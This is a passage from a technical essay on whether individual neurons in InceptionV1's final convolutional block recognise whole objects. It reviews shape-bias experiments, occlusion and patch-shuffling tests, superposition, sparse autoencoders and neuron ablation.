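| Removed | Method | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3×3 grid of patches | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6×6 grid of patches | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | Blurring that preserves edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
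| Colour | Conversion to greyscale | 100% | 92% | 95% |

They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. This corrects the texture account but gives little support to whole-object recognition, because a neuron that detects the rim of a wheel fails the configuration criterion, as does one that detects paint. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when image patches were shuffled, which agrees fairly well with Baker and colleagues' findings. However, the 3×3 shuffle is a mild test because each patch is about 75 pixels wide and can contain a whole head or a small object.

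Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. When any class was allowed as an answer, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks recognised the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. The usual score doesn't reflect this because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. GoogLeNet's 31.2% is such a ratio, so it doesn't show how well the network recognises shapes. On a new set of clearer images, the networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the classes differ.

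*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct test of whether networks use the arrangement of parts. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another, such as an elephant, in a different order. A network scores only if it recognises both objects, which would happen by chance for about 1% of pairs. Two vision transformers (networks with a different design from InceptionV1) with similar ImageNet accuracy scored 24% and 78%. Training on repainted photographs greatly raised a network's preference for shape in conflict images but barely changed this score. A preference for shape is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

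### A decision is not a neuron

All these experiments measured the decisions of whole networks, which may not show what individual neurons do. Suppose an image shows a cat with elephant skin. One mixed5b neuron recognises the cat's shape and adds 4 to the cat logit, while five others respond to the skin and each add 2 to the elephant logit. The network classifies the image as an elephant, by 10 to 4, even though one of its neurons recognises the cat's shape.

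Baker and colleagues call this "the latency problem", meaning that a network may have information about shape that other information outweighs. Burgert and colleagues likewise cite earlier work that found shape features in deeper layers, though networks did not consistently use those features to classify. *Shape or Texture* (2021) comes closer to the level of neurons by estimating how many neurons in a network encode shape. But a count for a layer doesn't show what any particular neuron in mixed5b responds to.

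### Testing one neuron with altered photographs

Researchers can apply similar alterations to a single neuron by recording its activation instead of the network's answer. Imagine three mixed5b neurons that all respond strongly to ordinary photographs of buses. One recognises whole buses, one detects rows of windows, and one detects roads. They should respond differently once the photographs change:

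| Image | Whole-bus neuron | Window neuron | Road neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus with its windows covered | Somewhat lower | Near zero | Unchanged |
| Row of windows alone | Low | High | Near zero |
| Bus cut into large patches and shuffled | Much lower | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Black silhouette of a bus | Hard to predict | Near zero | Near zero |
| Bus pasted onto a lake | Unchanged | Unchanged | Near zero |
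| Road with no bus | Near zero | Near zero | High |

Altered photographs look unlike anything in the training data, and a neuron's activation may fall for that reason alone. An activation that stays high is therefore easier to interpret than one that falls. If a neuron responds just as strongly after the patches of a bus photograph are shuffled, it doesn't need their original arrangement, but if it stops responding, the seams between the patches may be the cause. A fall is stronger evidence that the neuron needs the arrangement when an equally unnatural alteration that keeps the bus intact has little effect.

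The tests should also include photographs that activate the neuron only moderately. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that the strongest responses in VGG16 mostly encode the structure of parts, while weaker ones mostly encode texture. If the same is true of mixed5b, a neuron could pass every test on the bus photographs that activate it most and still respond weakly to windows in thousands of other photographs.

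### Covering parts and showing them alone

Occlusion means covering part of a photograph and measuring how much the activation falls. Covering two parts, separately and then together, gives more information than covering one. Brendel and Bethge used this idea on class scores. If the parts contribute independently, the loss from covering both should equal the sum of the separate losses. They found few interactions in VGG-16 between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and more in deeper networks. For a single neuron, the calculation could be:

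interaction = loss with both covered − (loss with windows covered + loss with wheels covered)

Suppose that the neuron's activation is 10 for the intact bus and zero with both parts covered:

| Activation without windows | Activation without wheels | Interaction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 − (6 + 4) = 0 | The parts add up |
| 1 | 1 | 10 − (9 + 9) = −8 | The neuron needs both |
| 9 | 9 | 10 − (1 + 1) = 8 | Either part is enough |

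An interaction of −8 doesn't show that a neuron recognises whole buses. The interaction doesn't test how the parts are arranged, so a neuron that needs windows and wheels in any positions would also give −8. A sensitive bus neuron should also still respond to a bus whose wheels are behind a parked car, so it shouldn't lose nearly all its activation when one part disappears.

The cover itself can affect the neuron. A grey rectangle has straight edges and corners, and on the side of a bus it may resemble a window. Repeating the test with covers of other colours, blurred covers, and covers of the same size elsewhere in the photograph helps separate the effect of the cover from the effect of losing the part.

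The reverse test is to show a part alone. This distinguishes a neuron that needs only one of the parts from one that recognises buses despite some missing parts, because the first should respond strongly to a wheel on a blank background. The wheel should stay the size it was on the bus, because enlarging it would change the wheel as well as its surroundings. A small cut-out also lowers the average response over positions, so the wheel should be compared with a complete bus at the same scale on the same blank background.

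Texture samples need care because they can contain whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues made some of their textures from crowds of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. A neuron that recognises whole bottles could respond strongly to such an image. A sample meant to show only the texture of a bus should contain window panes or paint, but no complete buses.

### Shuffling patches

Shuffling the patches of an image keeps most of the local detail but changes its arrangement. The effect depends on how large the patches are relative to the object. If a bus fills the frame, a 3×3 grid separates its front from its back, and a whole-bus neuron should respond much less. A wheel neuron may keep responding until the patches are small enough to cut through the wheels, and a paint neuron may keep responding with even smaller patches. If the bus is only 60 pixels wide, it may fit inside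 one patch, and then even a perfect whole-bus neuron should not respond less.

The cuts also create new edges and break existing ones. Anagrams avoid much of this problem because both arrangements use the same patches and both form a recognisable object. A neuron that recognises whole elephants should respond to the elephant arrangement and not to the wolf, while one that detects the painted surface should respond about equally to both.

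Parts can still form across the edges of the patches. An ear made from two neighbouring patches exists in only one of the arrangements, so a neuron that detects ears could be mistaken for one that detects elephants. Doshi and colleagues found that BagNets scored near chance, which rules out very small clues at the edges. But the BagNets that Brendel and Bethge describe use at most 33×33 pixels at a time, so the control does little to rule out an ear twice that width. The anagrams are also synthetic paintings, and a neuron that responds to elephants in photographs may not respond to either arrangement.

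### Silhouettes and backgrounds

A silhouette removes texture and all the detail inside the outline, so a neuron that responds to silhouettes of buses is not simply a window detector. But a neuron that does not respond to them may still recognise buses, because the silhouette of a bus is little more than a box, and the neuron might require windows arranged above wheels.

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the number of silhouettes recognised fell from 20 of 40 to seven when the figures were white on black, and to nine when they were red on white. If a test uses only black silhouettes, a response to dark objects could therefore be mistaken for a response to shape. Rearranging the silhouette helps to rule out a response to local contours. One method flips the bottom half and rejoins it to the top, but Doshi and colleagues point out that this leaves symmetrical shapes unchanged, such as many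 buses seen from the front.

Swapping the background requires at least four kinds of image: a bus on a road, a bus on a lake, a road without a bus and a lake without a bus. A whole-bus neuron should respond to the first two, and a road neuron to the two with a road. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille in which networks classified photographs better than chance even after the researchers removed the object, so the background can influence a classifier. The BagNets, however, mostly ignored backgrounds such as the forest around a deer.

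A bus pasted onto a lake can have a sharp outline, the wrong lighting or a strip of road under its wheels. Pasting the same cut-out onto a different road gives a useful comparison, because it has the same faults but the usual surroundings. Removing the bus from a photograph is harder, because a blank area in the shape of a bus preserves its silhouette. Photographs of similar roads that never contained a bus avoid this problem.

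## Neurons that respond to several things, and directions that respond to one

The tests that cover windows or shuffle patches examine one neuron at a time. Even if every neuron in mixed5b failed them, the block could still represent whole buses through a pattern of activations across neurons, none of which responds only to buses. Some researchers therefore look for objects in directions, which are weighted combinations of a block's neurons, rather than in individual neurons.

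### Cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 4e:55 in mixed4e, which produced the images of cats, foxes and cars, also responds to cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these have no subtle feature in common, because the neuron's visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons also make circuits hard to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

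In the "ideal" ImageNet classifier that Elhage and colleagues describe in a passage quoted in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, each neuron would fire for only one visual feature, such as a dog snout. One explanation for why real networks differ is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A layer with four neurons could store six objects like this:

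| Object | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Snail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron responds to three unrelated objects, but a linear output layer like InceptionV1's can still distinguish all six. It calculates the bus score by adding A and B and subtracting C and D. A bus scores 2, a snail scores −2 and the other four objects score 0.

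The scheme fails when several objects appear together. A picture of a cat and a tent activates all four neurons equally, as does a picture of a bus and a snail, so the layer can't distinguish the two. Superposition therefore works best when few of the stored features are present at once.

A block of 1,024 neurons allows far more combinations. If five neurons represented each object, there would be more than nine trillion possible sets, and two sets picked at random would share a neuron only about 2% of the time.

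Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, describing polysemanticity as the observation that neurons seem to correspond to several natural features. Suppose a bus gives two neurons activations of 2 and 1, and a cat gives them 1 and 2. Both neurons respond to both objects, but the layer stores only two features in two neurons. Doubling the second activation and subtracting the first gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the bus, so this combination responds only to the cat.

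Mixed5b could easily be in this second situation, because dropout encourages its neurons to share classes. They could therefore be polysemantic even if the block represented no more than 1,024 features. Superposition becomes more likely if the block also represents many things other than classes, such as hands, people and water.

### Mapping combinations of neurons

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) mapped the combinations of neurons that InceptionV1 commonly uses. It represents each combination as an activation vector, a list of all the neurons' activations in one cell of the grid. In mixed5b, this list has 1,024 numbers.

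The researchers ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, taken from a random cell away from the edges. They laid the vectors out on a plane with UMAP, a method that places similar vectors close together. Then they drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each square, and synthesised an image for each average.

To synthesise an image for an average vector v, the program adjusts the image so that its own activation vector h, at some position, increases this score:

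score = (h · v) × (cosine similarity of h and v)ⁿ

The first factor, the dot product, grows when the right neurons are active, but it can also grow because h is large overall. The second factor grows when the neurons are active in closer to the right proportions. Suppose one image has a dot product of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, while another has 6 and 0.9. The first image scores higher when n = 0 (10 to 6), but the second scores higher when n = 2 (about 4.9 to 1.6).

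Each square also has a label, the class its vectors support most. For earlier blocks the label depends on an approximation, but in mixed5b the class weights give it directly.

To see how a class develops across blocks, the researchers compared the parts of the map that support "cabbage" in three of them. Mixed3b mainly represents textures and simple patterns, and mixed4c represents things that many classes share, such as leaves and water. By mixed5b the images are more specific and seem to include more of the whole object. Similarly, sand and water occupy separate parts of the map in mixed4c, where both strongly support the class "sandbar", but in mixed5b they seem to have merged into a single activation vector.

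For "fireboat", the mixed4d atlas shows separate clusters of windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network must use the water to distinguish the two. The researchers say they picked these examples for brevity, so the examples illustrate such merging but don't measure how often it occurs.

These images look much more like objects than the collages that mixed5b's single neurons produce, as we would expect if the block represents objects through combinations of neurons. But an activation vector records everything active in a cell, which may be several features. If one mixed5b neuron responds to sand and another to water, both can be active in the same cell, because the receptive field covers the whole photograph. The atlas would then show a sandbar even though nothing in the block responds to sandbars as such. Likewise, an image of a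 cabbage could come from separate responses to leaves, green and roundness, in any arrangement.

The atlas also led the researchers to discover that adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", a mistake that a whole-object recogniser should not make. This result concerns class scores, but each score is a weighted sum of mixed5b's average activations, so the baseball must either activate something in mixed5b that counts as evidence for sharks or weaken the evidence for whales.

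The researchers acknowledge that an atlas depends on which photographs its vectors come from. Averaging can also hide rare combinations, since a few unusual vectors in a square barely affect its image.

In one sense, mixed5b must contain a direction for every class. The class weights for "school bus" define a weighted combination of the 1,024 neurons, so the school bus logit is the activation along that direction, plus a constant. We therefore learn little from finding a direction that responds to school buses, except that the network can classify them. Finding one without using the class weights or labels would be more informative.

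### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It receives activation vectors and learns to rebuild each one from a small number of directions:

activation vector ≈ constant + Σᵢ (activation of feature i × direction of feature i)

"Feature" here means a learned unit with its own direction. There are usually many more features than neurons, but only a few should be active for any one vector. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, in the common version, adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations.

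In the example with four neurons, a bus produces the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder could rebuild it from one feature for neuron A and another for neuron B, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature whose direction has length 1 and points equally along A and B needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours one bus feature over separate features for the two polysemantic neurons, even though the autoencoder is given no labels for buses.

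Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to InceptionV1, starting with five early layers, up to mixed3b.

Some of Gorton's clearest results concern curves. Earlier researchers had found a family of curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b, each responding most strongly to a different orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton measured how the autoencoder's features responded to synthetic curves at many angles, and found several that responded to the missing orientations. The network detects these curves with combinations of neurons. This is good evidence that a survey of single neurons can miss what a block represents, though only for a very simple kind of feature.

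The method also split up mixed neurons. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary feature and one for fur. Gorton calls the work a very early report and says she presents examples that seem representative, without systematically defending that impression.

### Object features in mixed5b

Gorton also applied sparse autoencoders to mixed5b in a 2024 post, *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*. According to Matthew Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, the post uses them to find interpretable features in polysemantic mixed5b neurons, and also traces a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b.

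This work is the most direct evidence that mixed5b holds features that its individual neurons don't show, though its subtitle describes it as a preliminary exploration. A feature can be "interpretable" without recognising a whole object, for example if it responds only to rows of window panes. If polysemantic neurons do separate into cleaner features, that is evidence against those neurons being object recognisers, but the cleaner features could still respond to objects, parts or textures.

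A circuit can help to settle this, because it shows what a feature consists of. Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit allows directions in place of neurons. The weight between two directions combines the weights between all their neurons:

weight between directions = Σ (share of earlier neuron × weight between the two neurons × share of later neuron)

Suppose a direction in mixed5a consists of a single window neuron. A direction in mixed5b combines 0.8 of one neuron with 0.6 of another, and the window neuron connects to those two neurons with weights of 2 and 1. The weight between the directions is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. With a 3×3 or 5×5 filter, a bus direction that depends on how the parts are arranged should have high weights from windows in the upper positions and from wheels in the lower ones.

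Bozoukov describes another way to trace circuits that doesn't need that formula. A researcher finds an activation vector associated with a feature, removes it, and checks which activation vector in the next block changes most. The feature whose direction is most similar to that vector is the next link in the circuit. This shows that one feature affects another in a particular photograph, but the effect may differ in other photographs.

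In an appendix to the early-vision paper, Gorton reports a preliminary experiment measuring how much of each mixed5b feature's direction lies on the neurons of the 5×5 branch. A small fraction of the features were concentrated on those neurons, while most were more spread out.

The network first combines mixed5b's branches when it computes the class scores, so if a bus feature is spread over several branches, no earlier part of the network adds up their contributions. Such a feature would be a regular pattern in the block's output, and it would affect the classification only through the class weights of its neurons.

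The appendix does not show how many features depend mainly on one neuron. A feature that consists of a single neuron in the 1×1 branch would have no weight on the 5×5 branch. The share of each feature's direction that lies on the neuron with the largest weight would be more useful for judging whether neurons recognise objects.

### What the branches specialise in

If the branches of a block specialised in different kinds of feature, researchers would know where to look for objects. Earlier work found that curve detectors are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole block and found that her curve features were concentrated there too. The most specialised feature had about 80% of its positive weight in that branch.

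Bozoukov extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e. He used the k-sparse autoencoder, which *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a way to control sparsity directly. It keeps only the k largest feature activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. Bozoukov set k to 32 and used 16 features per neuron, which gave the autoencoder for mixed4a 8,192 features.

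Most of the example features from the 5×5 branch respond to animals, except in mixed4a, where the branch seems to favour complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, they respond to animals in particular poses or places, such as those facing left or standing on the right of the picture. Mixed4c has both pose features and more general animal features. By mixed4d and mixed4e, the features seem to be specific to species. The 1×1 branch of mixed4d contains much of the weight of colour features.

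One of Bozoukov's circuits leads from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to an animal feature in mixed4c, then to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. This progression fits the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found, where neurons that respond to one pose come before neurons that respond to either pose.

The labels in the circuit diagram are less certain than they appear. The diagram's caption describes the mixed4c feature as detecting animal faces, but the main text describes it as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. Only a face feature would respond to a close-up of a cat's head at the top of the image. Measuring the feature's response to the same animal in different positions would show which description fits better.

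The training data may also favour objects. Bozoukov took the ten largest activation vectors from each photograph, to avoid using computation on backgrounds. This suits a search for animal features, but it makes the autoencoder less likely to learn features for roads or water. Where either a bus feature or a road feature could explain an activation, the results may include only the bus feature.

If species features are also concentrated in mixed5b's 5×5 branch, its 128 neurons would be a good place to look for whole animals. But Bozoukov's analysis stops at mixed4e, and Gorton's appendix describes mixed4e's features as distributed across the branches more like mixed3b's than mixed5b's. The pattern may therefore not hold in mixed5b.

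### Near the end of other networks

Researchers have also found polysemantic neurons near the output of other image classifiers. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony and colleagues separated such neurons in Inception V3 into directions that each responded to something more coherent. The user chooses how finely to separate the concepts, so the number of meanings a neuron appears to have depends partly on that choice.

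Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), kept the neuron as the unit and changed the description. They studied networks including ResNet-50, and described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

activation ≈ Σ (weight of concept × presence of concept)

For example, a neuron's activation might be described as 6 × bus + 3 × greenhouse. The photographs that activate it most would show buses, but if greenhouses were twice as common as buses, they would account for as much of its total activation. Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network, and that the images that produce its lower activations are often very different. A mixed5b neuron that responded to buses and greenhouses in this way would fail the specificity criterion for buses at any threshold low enough to include greenhouses.

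Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the final stage of a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, trained to distinguish types of aircraft. That stage is in a position comparable to mixed5b's. The autoencoder's features were only partly interpretable, and some were still polysemantic. They may be harder to name than features for cats and cars because the network had to separate very similar objects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an autoencoder will always find features in a final block that each respond to one kind of object.

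### Features that depend on the settings

A sparse autoencoder's features depend on choices that people make before training. Gorton gives an example from mixed3b, where neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. Her first autoencoder divided the neuron mainly into three features: one for each curve and one that responded to both. When she trained new autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. Someone who trained only the first autoencoder could have concluded that the network has a real double-curve feature.

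A stronger penalty helped here, but it can also merge features that should be separate. Suppose buses and roads have separate directions at right angles to each other, and a photograph of a bus on a road gives each an activation of 1. The penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2 with two features, but √2, or about 1.41, with one feature for "bus on a road". If most buses in the photographs are on roads, the penalty favours the combined feature. That feature would look like an excellent bus detector unless it was tested on buses without roads, such as a bus pasted onto a lake.

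The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A small autoencoder might find a single bus feature in mixed5b, while a larger one might find separate features for school buses seen from the front, school buses seen from the side and city buses at night. None of these narrower features would respond to buses in general, even though the block itself had not changed. But a small autoencoder may miss some features. Gao and colleagues argue that recovering all the relevant features of a language model takes a very large autoencoder. Large autoencoders tend to contain many dead features, which never or almost never activate. Bozoukov cites one with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

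Autoencoder settings that suit language models may also be wrong for images. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models, reports that effective autoencoders for vision can be much less sparse than those for language, meaning that more features are active at once. If an accurate description of mixed5b needs hundreds of active features in each cell, calling one of them "the bus feature" leaves out most of what the block contains. *Prisma* also reports that replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt versions sometimes lowers the model's loss. The rebuilt activations therefore differ from the originals in ways that affect the model's performance, so they are not simply a more readable copy.

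Showing only selected features can make an autoencoder's results look cleaner than they are. With 16 features per neuron, an autoencoder for mixed5b would have 16,384. If only one in a thousand looked like a whole object, there would still be 16 to display. A fair comparison would put them beside the 16 best neurons or a random sample of features. Researchers could also train an autoencoder on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights, which has learned nothing about objects. If people find the features from this copy almost as easy to name, ease of naming is poor evidence that the trained network uses the features found in it.

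For each feature, Gorton divided the range of activations from zero to the maximum into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each, which avoids the common practice of showing only those with the highest activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that looking at photographs isn't enough and that researchers should test interpretations with controlled experiments. Their method pairs each feature's example photographs with a direction that researchers can strengthen or weaken inside the network to see what changes.

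We therefore have to test a learned bus direction on the same shuffled buses, bare roads and isolated windows that we use to test a neuron. If it passed, mixed5b would represent whole buses. We could attribute that to one neuron only if nearly all of the direction's weight were on that neuron.

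## What happens when neurons are removed

Altered photographs show what activates a neuron, but not whether the neuron affects the network's output. Researchers test this by ablation, replacing the neuron's activation with another value and measuring how the output changes.

In most of InceptionV1, finding out what happens when a neuron is removed takes an experiment, because later blocks process the changed activation in complicated ways. But in mixed5b, the effect on the logits can be calculated exactly with arithmetic.

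### The exact effect on the logits

Each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of mixed5b's 1,024 average activations. Setting neuron n to zero therefore has this effect on class k:

change in logit of class k = −(weight from neuron n to class k × average activation of neuron n)

Removing a neuron from mixed5b leaves the other 1,023 terms in each class's logit unchanged, and no later layer can compensate for the loss. If a car neuron were removed from mixed4c instead, the mixed4d neurons it normally inhibits might become more active and make up part of the loss.

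Whether removing a neuron changes the network's prediction depends on how far the top class is ahead and how much the neuron contributes to that lead. Suppose that school bus and greenhouse are the only plausible classes for a photograph, and the school bus logit is 2 higher. Softmax then gives school bus a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or .88. Removing a neuron that contributes 1 to this lead leaves a lead of 1 and a probability of .73, so the prediction is still school bus. Removing a neuron that contributes 3 puts school bus 1 behind, which lowers its probability to .27 and changes the prediction to greenhouse.

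The change in the logits is a better measure of a neuron's contribution than accuracy, because removing a neuron can change the logits without changing the answer. Removing the neuron that contributes 1 divides the odds of school bus by 2.7, but the answer stays the same. If the lead were 10, removing the neuron that contributes 3 wouldn't change the answer either.

### What to put in the neuron's place

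Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of photographs, and resampling ablation uses its value on another photograph, picked at random. In mixed5b, the same formula covers all of them:

change in logit = weight × (replacement − original activation)

Suppose that the neuron that contributes 3 to the lead has an average activation of 3 on the bus photograph, so that each unit of activation adds 1 to the lead:

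| Replacement | New activation | Lead of school bus | Probability of school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | .88 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | .27 |
| Mean over all photographs | 0.5 | −0.5 | .38 |
| Value from a randomly picked photograph, here another bus | 2 | 1 | .73 |

Setting a neuron to zero is the simplest way to remove it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value to a network. Zero is less arbitrary for mixed5b, because dropout set each neuron's average to zero in 40% of training steps. But zero ablation can still exaggerate a neuron's importance. If a neuron had an activation of 10 on every photograph, it would carry no information about any of them, yet zeroing it could change the logits a great deal. Mean ablation would leave the activation at 10 and so would correctly have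 no effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can do damage. The replacement can delete information about the input, which is what researchers want to measure, or insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If the network is processing a photograph of a lake, giving a bus neuron its activation from a bus photograph is spoofing, because it adds evidence for a bus that isn't there.

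To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which it has to supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. In mixed5b the best constant would be easy to find, because the logits change in proportion to it and the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

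Mean ablation can, however, do more damage than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used zero ablation for the rest of their experiments. A result for a mixed5b neuron should hold under both methods before anyone relies on it.

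### Are selective neurons more important?

If neurons that recognise objects are central to classification, removing a highly selective neuron should harm performance more than removing an unselective one. Morcos and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They calculated each neuron's selectivity for the class that activated it most (the measure Gale and colleagues call CCMAS), then set the neuron to zero and measured the increase in loss on test images.

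A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage its removal caused. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was .095 in the digit network and −.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing less selective neurons tended to do more harm. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might be harmful, and that studying them, or the images that activate them most, could be misleading.

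The negative correlation came mostly from early layers. In later layers, which are more relevant to mixed5b, there was no relationship. The logit formula suggests why there need not be one. CCMAS is a ratio, so even a neuron with tiny activations can have a perfect score, but removing it would barely change any logit unless its class weights were very large.

Morcos and colleagues also measured damage over all classes together. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-percentage-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50 ÷ 365, or about 0.14 points. A neuron that the network needs only for recognising buses would therefore look unimportant by this measure.

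### Losses for particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scenes. They zeroed one neuron at a time and looked at the effect on each class separately.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

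The worst-affected of 365 classes will show a larger loss than a typical class, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in the same layer for comparison. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a neuron did. The damage is therefore concentrated in particular classes partly because of the neurons themselves, and not only because the worst of many classes was picked.

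They confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the loss in overall accuracy, but found that it does help to predict the largest loss in a single class. The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of damage. A classifier that used each neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes correctly predicted the worst-affected class for only 38% of neurons, though this is far better than guessing.

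Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to small groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. They measured how accurately the network distinguished one class from all the others, weighting both sides equally so that guessing would score 50%. The four neurons that most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" when removed individually detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

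| Neurons removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by importance on training photographs, then used other photographs to measure the effect of removing them, to avoid choosing neurons that looked important by chance. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

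So a few neurons can carry most of the evidence for a class. But none of the four most important neurons for ski resorts detected a ski resort. The network combined evidence from several things that ski resorts contain. An object classifier could recognise a bus in the same way, using separate neurons for windows, wheels and paint, and removing those neurons would harm bus recognition just as much. Bau and colleagues also found that neurons that best matched human concepts tended to be important to many classes rather than just one.

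### Can a network do without selective neurons?

Ablation measures how much a trained network depends on a neuron, not whether the network had to develop such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced mean selectivity from .35 to .22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 with a 2% change in accuracy. Even the smallest positive α reduced accuracy, and with the largest, the ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%.

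These networks could evidently classify well without very selective neurons. InceptionV1 may still depend on a bus neuron, even if another training run could have produced an equally accurate network without one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that examining class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks work, but that doesn't follow for a particular trained network.

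Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons. In most layers, even the most selective combination they could find became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, its selectivity hardly changed, as we would expect in layers so close to the class scores.

Retraining a network after removing neurons also tests whether it can learn to do without them, not whether it relied on them before. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed up to 80% of the filters in single layers of VGG-19 and recovered most of the lost accuracy with a little further training. Failure to recover is also hard to interpret, because the network may simply have lost too much capacity. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural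 Networks?* (2026) notes this problem, though it removes individual weights instead of whole neurons.

### Removing neurons from InceptionV1

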